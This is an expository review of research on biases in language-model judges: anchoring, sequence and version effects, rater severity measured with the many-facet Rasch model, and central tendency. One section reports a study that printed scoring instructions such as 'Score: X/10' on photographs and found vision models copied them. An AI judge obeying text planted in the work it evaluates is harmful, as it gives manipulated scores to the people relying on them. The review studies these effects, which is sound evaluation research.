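In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts' scores.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the first number influenced the second, because a single overall impression could produce both. Changing the order is a better test. Agreement between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.40 when coherence was scored first, 0.36 when it was third and 0.37 when it was fourth. This is some evidence that earlier sub-scores interfere with later ones, but the differences are small. Scoring each quality in a separate call removes the earlier numbers, and *LLM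 Judges as Raters* (2026) found that this halved the halo effect.

### Numbers in pictures

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed on each of 700 street photographs an instruction to rate the image 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 out of 10. Six models that can read images then rated each picture's visual appeal from 0 to 10. The printed number accounted for 18% to 77% of the variation in the scores. The most susceptible model, Qwen3-VL-8B, always copied a printed 2, 4, 6 or 8 when it answered without reasoning first.

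The printed text was an instruction, so copying it could again be a case of following instructions. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three models. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model. "Score: X/10" generally had the strongest effect and "Another person rated this X/10" the weakest. Since "Score: X/10" isn't an instruction, following instructions can't explain the whole effect.

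### Verdicts on other work

To save money, developers often have a judge assess many items in one conversation, where its earlier verdicts stay in the prompt. These verdicts are usually words such as "yes" or "reject", but they might affect the next verdict as a number would. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to approve or reject code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Five had as much effect as fifty, and items on which the model was uncertain shifted about twice as much as the others. The direction of the shift is less certain than its size, because Temkit describes it as a pull towards the earlier verdicts but reports a negative average, which means a shift away from them under the paper's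 own formula.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that judges tended to shift away from their previous verdict. Three judges each assessed the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance, and the other two judges showed the same tendency. Similarly, in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), judges rated the relevance of documents in batches and gave lower scores to documents that followed highly relevant ones.

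An earlier item can affect a judge through both its content and its verdict. A strong proposal makes the next one look weaker by comparison, while a written "accept" might make another "accept" more likely. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases separately and found that they push decisions in opposite directions. In most batches, good content and favourable verdicts come together, so the net shift depends on which effect is stronger. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), showing judges what other AI agents had contributed raised some judges' ratings of an identical answer and lowered others'.

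### When an earlier score is evidence

A judge may be right to move towards an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random, but the prompt presented them as genuine and the judges had no way to tell that they weren't. In a real revision loop, the earlier score would come from a judge that had read a very similar text. A second human marker who sees the first mark may likewise be right to move towards it.

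How far a rational judge should move depends on how reliable the two scores are. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the best combination is a weighted average:

combined score = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score

w = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (error of earlier score)²]

Here "error" means the standard deviation of a score's errors. Suppose a judge would give a text 4.2 with an error of 0.5, and the earlier score is 3.0 with an error of 1.0. Then the earlier score's weight, w, is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the combined score is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.96. With a cut-off of 4, the judge should reject a text that it would have accepted without the earlier score.

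The right weight is smaller if the writer has revised the text since. If revisions typically change its quality by a point in either direction, the squared error of the earlier score rises from 1 to 2. The weight drops to 0.11, the combined score is 4.07, and the judge should accept. Shared errors reduce the weight too. If the two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the general formula gives this example a weight of exactly zero:

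w = (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0) / (0.25 + 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0) = 0

A judge shown its own earlier score should often ignore it, because a second run of the same model is likely to repeat many of the same errors.

GPT-4.1's weight of about 0.27 on the summary could be reasonable. The compliance labels are open to the same objection. The classifier was right on 49.7% of the 441 samples, and GPT-4.1's results with the plain prompt work out to 48.8%, so GPT-4.1 had good reason to give the classifier's labels some weight. But the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only the wrong labels, which could only do harm. The researchers would have had to show it the correct ones as well to find out whether the labels make it less accurate overall.

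*Who Makes the Decision?* cites an argument that tests should measure selective trust (following good information and rejecting bad) rather than resistance alone. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) has a design that suits this, since it gives models reviewing scientific papers a range of guide scores and, in a separate condition, the human reviewers' actual score.

Some experiments avoid the objection by making it clear that the number is worthless. Jhang told models that an anchor came from a random-number generator, and Qwen3-8B followed it anyway, but that test was about facts, not scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues came close when they warned GPT-4.1 that the metadata must not affect its judgment. A drop of 0.46 points remained, which is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence, particularly since it no longer depended on what the earlier score was.

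Other experiments compare how strongly a model responds to information with how strongly a rational model would. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice of known accuracy. When the advice contradicted a model's first answer, the model's confidence changed 2.6 times as much as Bayes's rule would justify, but its response to supporting advice was about right. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), models recommended investments based partly on a client's answer about risk, which was an unreliable guide to the client's real attitude. A rational adviser would have responded to that answer only 0.33 times as strongly as usual, but seven models responded 0.77 to 1.00 times as strongly. Neither study is about scoring work, but both suggest that models can give outside information too much weight even when they should give it some.

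Shalankin's results with pictures also count against the evidence explanation. A model that treats a number as evidence should respond most when the prompt presents the number as another person's rating, but that wording generally had the weakest effect.

The objection also fails when a judge reports something it could see was false. A stated count of six errors is a good reason to look again, but it cannot justify reporting spaces that are not in the text. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a similar case in which the prompt included a false verdict from a supposed expert rather than a number. A judge with access to a database had to decide whether an AI agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. The judge confirmed in the database that all 200 rows were there, but failed the agent anyway.

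## Severity, and how to separate it from quality

A low earlier score in the prompt can lower a judge's scores, but some raters give low scores without that influence because they are strict. Medical examiners call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, the physician William Osler described the problem in 1913. A 1974 report on the British physicians' clinical examination identified one examiner as a hawk. In that examiner's group, 46.3% of candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest.

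An examiner with a low pass rate may be strict or may have seen weak candidates. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, separated the two by comparing examiners who had assessed the same candidates on the same tasks. Each of 10,145 candidates performed seven tasks in front of two examiners, which gave 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners. Differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variation in that examination. In a 2008 study of a communication skills test, they accounted for 44%, more than four times the share due to differences between students.

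### Why agreement statistics miss severity

Examination boards usually check raters by having two of them mark the same work and measuring how well they agree. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes shows how this check can mislead. Eighteen trained specialists had marked 307 essays from a German language examination on a four-level scale, with two raters for each essay.

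Raters 13 and 03 chose the same level for only 5 of the 21 essays they both marked, yet their scores correlated at 0.66. In all 16 disagreements, Rater 03 gave the higher level. The two raters ranked the essays similarly but differed in strictness, which correlation does not measure.

Counting identical scores catches this case but fails in another. Raters 13 and 16 agreed exactly on 12 of 20 essays and their scores correlated at 0.84, among the best results in the group. When Eckes compared all 18 raters, these two were the strictest. They agreed because they were about equally strict, and both scored candidates well below what most of their colleagues would have given. Similarly, a judge could closely match one strict teacher's marks and fail pupils whom most teachers would pass.

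### The many-facet Rasch model

A low score can come from poor work or from a strict rater, so researchers have to estimate quality and severity together. John Michael Linacre published a model for this in 1989, extending a model of test answers by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the work, the criterion or the rater. The many-facet Rasch model has one equation:

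ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular piece of work a score of k on a particular criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below.
- θ is the quality of the work.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, meaning how hard it is to score well on it.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k.

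The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of one score over the score below it. The terms on the right are all measured in logits. Each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7, and each extra logit of severity divides them by the same factor.

Suppose a lenient rater (α = −1) and a severe rater (α = 1) score the same answer on a scale from 1 to 4. The answer's quality is 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3 and 4 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For the severe rater, the three log-odds are:

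- 2 over 1: 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the odds are 4.48
- 3 over 2: 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the odds are 1
- 4 over 3: 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so the odds are 0.22

We can turn these odds into probabilities by giving the score of 1 a weight of 1 and multiplying by the odds at each step to get the next score's weight. The weights are 1, 4.48, 4.48 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 10.96, gives the last column of the table. The same calculation for the lenient rater gives the middle column.

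| Score | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 9.1% |
| Average score | 3.54 | 2.50 |

The lenient rater will probably give the answer full marks, and the severe rater will do so about one time in eleven. A rater of average severity (α = 0) would give it a mean score of 3.09, which examiners call the fair score.

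The gap in points produced by a given difference in severity depends on the answer's quality. If the quality were 4.5 instead of 1.5, the two raters would average 3.97 and 3.80. They would still differ in severity by two logits, but the gap in points would shrink from 1.04 to 0.17 because both averages would be close to the top of the scale.

### Estimating severity from real scores

Nobody knows the quality or the severity in advance. A computer program estimates both by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable, which works only if the raters' work overlaps. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) gives the example of one examiner who marks every answer to the first question while another marks every answer to the second. If the second set of marks is lower, the question may be harder or the examiner stricter, and the data cannot show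 which. Rotating the examiners between questions and candidates solves the problem. In the German examination, one extra rater marked two essays from each colleague's pile so that all 18 could be compared.

The model also has no natural zero. Adding one logit to the quality of every answer and to the severity of every rater leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Severity is therefore measured relative to a reference, usually the panel's average or a set of human scores. We can't tell from the model alone whether the whole panel is too strict.

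Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an examination for laboratory technicians, in which 15 examiners marked 287 candidates on 15 items. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but after adjusting for their examiners' severity, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 logits. The two were indistinguishable, since each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.27 logits. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

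The 15 examiners and the raters of the German essays had all received thorough training, yet the essay raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of the candidates' abilities. In fair scores, the strictest essay rater was 1.23 levels below the most lenient on a four-level scale. One candidate's actual marks averaged 4.33, which earned the second-highest level, but the fair score of 4.84 would have earned the highest.

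### Assumptions and misfit

The equation describes each rater with a single number, so it assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with good and bad work, on every criterion and from the first essay to the last. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out two further assumptions: that all raters are equally consistent and that every criterion separates strong from weak work equally well. They propose a model that drops these restrictions and also lets the previous piece of work influence the next score, as in the sequence effects psychologists find in human ratings.

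A more complicated model does not always change the results. When Linacre and colleagues gave each examiner a personal set of thresholds, the order of the candidates barely changed (the two orders correlated at 0.998).

Researchers check the assumptions by comparing each score with the model's prediction. In the example above, the model predicts an average of 2.5 from the severe rater, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A score of 4 is 1.9 standard deviations too high, and squaring this gives 3.7. A score of 3 gives 0.4. Outfit is the average of these squares over all of a rater's scores. A related statistic, infit, gives less weight to isolated unexpected scores. Both should be about 1, and researchers commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5.

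A value well above 1 means the rater is erratic, so one severity figure describes them poorly. A value well below 1 means the scores are more predictable than the model expects. The rater may be avoiding the ends of the scale or giving every criterion the same score, or two raters may have consulted each other. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters or the rubric, rather than as a reason to adjust the model.

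### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, applies these methods to essay marking, following a plan fixed before data collection. It used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition in automated marking. The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each scored every essay three times, except for one that was no longer available for the English essays, and the calls cost about $460 in total. The judges gave only scores, with no written reasoning, so judges that reason first might behave differently.

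The Portuguese essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge, averaging 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, averaging 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point gap, their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, and every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing between the two by correlation would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

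The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked which essay. They are weak evidence that a particular judge is too strict, but the 219-point gap between the judges does not depend on them.

Two trained human raters scored the English essays. On each of the four essay tasks, their averages differed by 1% of the scale or less. The judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, and every judge was stricter than the human raters on every task. A group of eleven will naturally have a wider range than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of the human pairs.

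That ratio depends as much on the human pairs as on the judges. The 18 raters of the German essays spanned 1.23 points on a scale from 2 to 5, or 41% of its length, a wider spread than the judges showed on any of the English tasks. Judges vary much more than a well-matched pair of raters, but some panels of trained people vary just as widely.

These judges' scores were too predictable to fit the many-facet Rasch model well, with infit values from 0.11 to 0.78. This is probably because each judge gave all five sub-scores in one reply and the sub-scores moved together. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a description and checked the results against simple averages, which put the judges in the same order of severity. Simple averages are enough here because every judge scored the same essays. Examination boards can rarely arrange for all their human raters to do this, so they need the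 model to compare raters who scored different essays.

Severity also explains only part of the judges' disagreement. It accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the Portuguese scores, and another 14.3% came from disagreements about particular essays that remained after adjusting for each judge's overall severity. Some of these disagreements were systematic, since several judges were relatively harder on good essays than on weak ones.

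### Severity depends on the prompt

Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics to see whether the same judges would remain the strictest. The reported rank correlation between the old and new wording was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.56 for English. This means that, of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 judges, about 3 changed order in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The judges still differed widely with the new wording. On one English task, their average scores spanned 26% of the scale, compared with 33% under the old wording. But in English, one judge may be stricter than another under only one version of the rubric.

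Replacing the five sub-scores with a single overall score also changed the judges' severity, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction and 0.41 in the other. Severity also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the 12 judges on the Portuguese essays but only the sixth strictest of 11 on the English ones. The temperature setting had little effect, shifting severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

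Sachdeva and Boudol found similar effects in their study of hateful comments, also from August 2026. They started with a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people, which gives each comment a degree of hatefulness and each of ten questions a difficulty. They kept these values fixed and estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine judges, using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

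A higher score on this scale means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine judges were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the median, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

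In a wider comparison of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to people. The correlation was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity. Models from the same company often differed considerably. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, reasoning or finer judgment could explain the trend, but their data cannot separate these causes.

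Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the judges more severe. The change was statistically significant for four judges, all among the less capable. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, and its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Asking each question in a separate prompt left the judges' severity ranking largely intact, but MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

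A single severity figure also hid opposite tendencies within the same judge. The judges needed stronger content than people did to call a comment violent or genocidal, but all nine applied the general label of hate speech more readily than their overall severity would predict. About 88% of both people and judges considered one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of judges. Sachdeva and Boudol think the judges read the questions about extreme content more literally.

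Severity also varied with the target of the comment. All nine judges flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. This breaks the assumption that a rater is equally strict with everything, so subtracting each judge's average severity would leave the differences between groups in place. The judges agreed well even on questions where their thresholds were in the wrong order, so high agreement didn't show that their ratings were sound.

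### Agreement on quality and on hard cases

The many-facet Rasch model can also identify scores that quality, severity and the criterion don't explain. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (October 2026) used this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* to examine whether people and judges have trouble with the same cases. Eight people and 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated each of 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

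Cong and colleagues fitted one model to the human ratings and another to the judges' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then averaged the distances between the actual and predicted ratings, and they call this average residual hardness. For example, if the model predicts 3.5, 4 and 3 from three raters who give 2, 4 and 5, the distances are 1.5, 0 and 2, and the residual hardness is 1.17. Residual hardness is high when raters disagree in ways that their severity cannot explain.

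People and judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard (0.09). Weak judges were not the main reason for the disagreement about hardness, because comparing only the three human experts with the seven largest judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09.

Some of this gap is probably noise. Quality estimates draw on ratings for all four criteria, whereas the experts' hardness figure for each case uses only three ratings, so even two panels that struggled with the same cases would get a correlation well below 1. Cong and colleagues also warn that residual hardness can reflect poor model fit as well as real difficulty.

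The differences between criteria are harder to attribute to noise. The researchers called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people. Judging consistency requires carefully comparing the facts in a summary with those in the article, which small models may do unreliably, while people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent. So a judge may be unreliable even on cases where human raters readily agree.

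### A new version is a new rater

Sunkavalli's study includes five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how the average score for the same Portuguese essays changed, along with two measures of agreement with the human scores. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
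|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and they went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its pupils' average would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if the pupils wrote as well as before, while the correlation with human scores would rise slightly.

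Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not kappa. Kappa is partly sensitive to severity, so a large drop is a useful warning, but a developer cannot tell from it whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

A new judge can differ from the old one in more than severity. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 judge calls, concludes that the overall level of the scores, which aspects of the work they reflect, and how finely they separate good work from bad can all change independently. A newer judge is also not reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. They found a robust improvement only between the smallest Qwen3 model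 and the next size up.

Changing a judge's instructions can have the same effect as changing its model. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested whether software could distinguish a judge that had become stricter from a decline in the work. The stricter judge used the same model, with added instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A company that saw only the falling average score would not know whether its product or its judge had changed.

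The many-facet Rasch model therefore works as a description of language-model judges, since it puts people and models on one scale. The comparison is weaker as an account of what severity is. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* defines a human rater's severity as the standards that person applies, which come from their view of the task and the profession. A model judge's severity is a property of one model version with one prompt, and it can be very stable as long as both stay the same. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges gave repeatable scores from a single call, though repeating the call brought them no closer to the human scores.

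The provider partly controls whether both stay the same. Several of the model names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different model. Regular checks with 12 fixed essays found no such silent change during the study, but Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, and anyone relying on it would have had to switch.

In an examination with 1,259 examiners, a severe examiner lowers the scores of only the candidates they mark. When one judge marks everyone, all the candidates in a given year face the same severity, which is fairer to them. But if the judge changes before the next year, every candidate's score can shift, and there are no other examiners' marks to reveal the change.

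## Central tendency: scores drawn towards the middle

A rater with central tendency can have the right average and still score the best work too low and the worst too high. The psychologist Harry Hollingworth described the effect in 1910. People who reproduced a series of arm movements made the short ones too long and the long ones too short. They reproduced lengths near the middle of the series accurately, and the accurate length shifted when Hollingworth changed the range. People therefore made the same movement too long in a series of longer movements and too short in a series of shorter ones.

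### Caution and shrinkage

One explanation is caution. A rater is more likely to have to defend a 1 or a 5 than a 3, so someone who fears complaints avoids both ends of the scale. If caution is the cause, scores should spread out once extreme scores carry no risk, even when the work is hard to judge.

Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues developed the other explanation, that central tendency is a sensible response to noisy perception. Suppose a marker's impressions of essays are right on average but contain random errors. An essay that seems outstanding is more likely to be a good one that the marker overrated than an even better one that the marker underrated, simply because merely good essays are more common. The best guess is therefore somewhere between the impression and the average essay. Over many essays of the same quality, the average score is:

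score = (1 − k) × quality + k × centre

k = (error of the impression)² / [(error of the impression)² + (spread of quality)²]

The error and the spread are both standard deviations. If the spread in essay quality is 1 point and the error in the marker's impressions is 0.5 points, k is 0.2, and an essay worth 5 on a scale centred on 3 gets 4.6 on average. If the error is 1 point, k is 0.5 and the same essay gets 4 on average. Shrinking then takes a full point from this essay, but it halves the marker's average squared error.

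In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) fitted a weighted average of this kind to nine language models' estimates of positions, line lengths, distances and durations. When Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio of two lines, its answers drifted towards the centre of the range, much as people's do. Very accurate models showed little drift, as the formula implies. But each prompt included the model's earlier trials and answers, so the model could work out where the centre was. A judge that sees one text per prompt has no earlier trials to use, so any centre must come from its training, the instructions or the scale.

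An anchor can produce the same scores as central tendency. If a rater sees the number 3 before every judgment and moves a quarter of the way towards it, answers worth 1 to 5 get 1.5, 2.25, 3, 3.75 and 4.5. A rater who sees no number but has a k of 0.25 and a centre of 3 gives the same five scores. Ma and colleagues point out that a pull towards any fixed number fits the same straight line.

Researchers therefore have to change something and see whether the line moves. If the anchor becomes 5, the first rater's scores rise to between 2 and 5, while the second rater's stay the same. If shrinkage is the cause, making the work harder to judge should increase k. Ma and colleagues did this by blurring pictures, among other changes, and found that the more capable models often shifted in the predicted direction.

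### How sorting by human scores creates compression

To test a judge for central tendency, researchers usually sort work by its human score and average the judge's scores at each level. This method can make a perfect judge's scores look compressed towards the middle.

Suppose 100 essays deserve each score from 1 to 5. A human marker scores a tenth of each group one point too high and a tenth one point too low, except where the scale ends. The essays the marker gave a 5 then include 90 that deserve it and 10 that deserve a 4. A perfect judge gives these essays an average of 4.9, and gives the marker's 1s an average of 1.1. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes the judge's scores look drawn towards the middle, although the marker made all the mistakes.

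The distortion grows when extreme work is rare. If only 20 essays deserve a 5 and 200 deserve a 4, the same marker gives a 5 to 18 of the first group and 20 of the second. The perfect judge would give those 38 essays an average of about 4.5.

Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the judge with a second human rater, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting. The second rater will also score the top group lower than the first rater did, so a perfect judge will no longer seem to draw scores towards the middle. If both raters have some central tendency, the test shows only whether the judge has more.

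In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. These essays have only one human score each, and Sunkavalli regards the figures as inflated upper limits. The English essays have two human scores each, which made the better test possible. The table gives the median slope for the 11 judges on each set. A negative slope means that the judges' scores fell further below the second rater's as the essays improved.

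| English essay set | Median slope, points | Slope as share of the scale | Judges' average severity, share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3.28 | −27% | 31% |
| 1 | −0.72 | −14% | 24% |
| 2 | No compression | – | 14% |
| 8 | +2.04 | +8% | 8% |

On sets 1 and 7, all 11 judges compressed the scale. On set 8, which consists of long narrative essays, the usual pattern reversed and the judges were relatively harder on weak work.

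The sets rank in the same order by severity as by compression, which suggests a simpler explanation than central tendency. A judge that would take two points off every essay cannot do so when an essay already deserves the lowest score. Weak essays therefore lose fewer points than strong ones, which compresses the scores even if the judge has no preference for the middle. Four sets are too few to establish this, but anyone who finds compression in a severe judge should check how many scores are at the bottom of the scale.

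Judges can also compress scores towards a point well away from the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five automatic judges, three of them language models, with human ratings of 258 essays by learners of English. Each essay was scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. When the human score rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average. When one human rater's score rose by one level, the other's rose by 0.50 levels.

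That comparison favors the judges. Their target was the average of two ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge as good as one human rater should have exceeded 0.50.

The formula gives the centre towards which the scores were drawn. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a slope of 0.44, which makes k 0.56, and its scores averaged 0.77 levels below the human ones. Dividing 0.77 by 0.56 puts the centre about 1.4 levels below the average human score, and well below the middle of the scale. The human raters used the lowest possible score in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave it in 376 of 1,548 cases, so it was not avoiding extreme scores.

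### The clock-drawing study

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) makes the most direct claim that language-model judges share the human bias. In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers used 597 drawings from a long-running US study of people aged 65 and over, with 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and the 97 available at 0.

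Four language models scored the drawings from a short rubric at a temperature of 0, giving only a number with no reasoning. The researchers compared them with vision models trained on other drawings from the same study and the human scores for those drawings. The table includes the best of these vision models. Its last two columns treat scores of 0 to 3 as a sign of impairment, as the researchers did.

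| Rater | Average error, points | Within one point | Human score 0–3, flagged as impaired | Human score 4–5, passed as intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 is within one point of the human score as often as the vision model, but many of its errors are at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, it scored 57 as 1. Of the 100 with a human score of 5, it scored 60 as 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3 as 5. GPT-5 made the same kind of error on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

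Zhang and colleagues then tested two possible causes. GPT-5 may have lacked a clear standard for a 0 or a 5, so they added 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each score. The average error fell to 0.56 points. GPT-5 scored 52% of the fives correctly, up from 22%, but only 41% of the zeros, up from 35%.

Medical language might also have made the model cautious, so Zhang and colleagues removed it in another prompt and described the task as judging image quality. The share of correct fives fell to 5%, and zeros hardly changed, at 37%. This is some evidence against the idea that caution about making a diagnosis kept the model from giving extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that models learn human raters' tendency to avoid extreme scores when developers train them on human preferences. They did not test this idea, for example by comparing a model before and after such training.

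The statistical trap applies to these results because the researchers sorted the drawings by a single human score and had no second rater. Taking equal numbers of drawings at each score does not help, since it balances the human scores and not the drawings' true quality. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 drawings in the full test set were scored 0, so if clinicians had mistakenly given a 0 to even a small fraction of the much larger group that deserved a 1, many of the 97 would deserve a 1. Sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain the fives, though, because more than half of the drawings marked 5 would have to deserve a lower score.

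The vision model is a partial control because it was compared with the same human scores. Errors towards the middle of the scale affected 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the vision model's. But GPT-5 also made more errors of every kind. The reported averages imply that it gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings, compared with about 42% for the vision model, so errors towards the middle made up about 60% of each model's errors. GPT-5's scores rose slightly less steeply with the human scores, but the difference in slope was only 0.049, or a quarter of a point over the whole scale. Part of that difference may come from the vision model's training, which fitted it to how these particular clinicians used the scale.

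GPT-5's use of the top score does not look like shrinkage either. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a human score of 4 and to only 22 with a human score of 5. Zhang and colleagues see this as proof that the model can give a 5 but withholds it from drawings that deserve one. But a judge that was merely reluctant to give a 5 would still give it more often to the better drawings. GPT-5's threshold between good and excellent clocks seems to differ from the clinicians', which would also explain why scored examples helped so much there.

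The zeros are different. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of them and to only two of the ones, so it could distinguish the two groups to some extent but used the lowest score very sparingly. The prompt identified the picture as a clock drawing, which may have made GPT-5 less likely to call anything unrecognisable.

The other three judges, by contrast, flagged nearly all the poor drawings but passed fewer than half of the good ones, so much of their error at the upper end is severity. Scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 would not change the screening result, because neither error crosses the cut-off.

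### Crowding at other scores

Many judges cluster their scores around a point other than the middle. Li and colleagues found that, on a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small favoured 4. These preferences largely persisted when the researchers changed the rubric's order and labels, except in the small Qwen3-8B. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' own ratings, a Llama model gave almost everything an 8.

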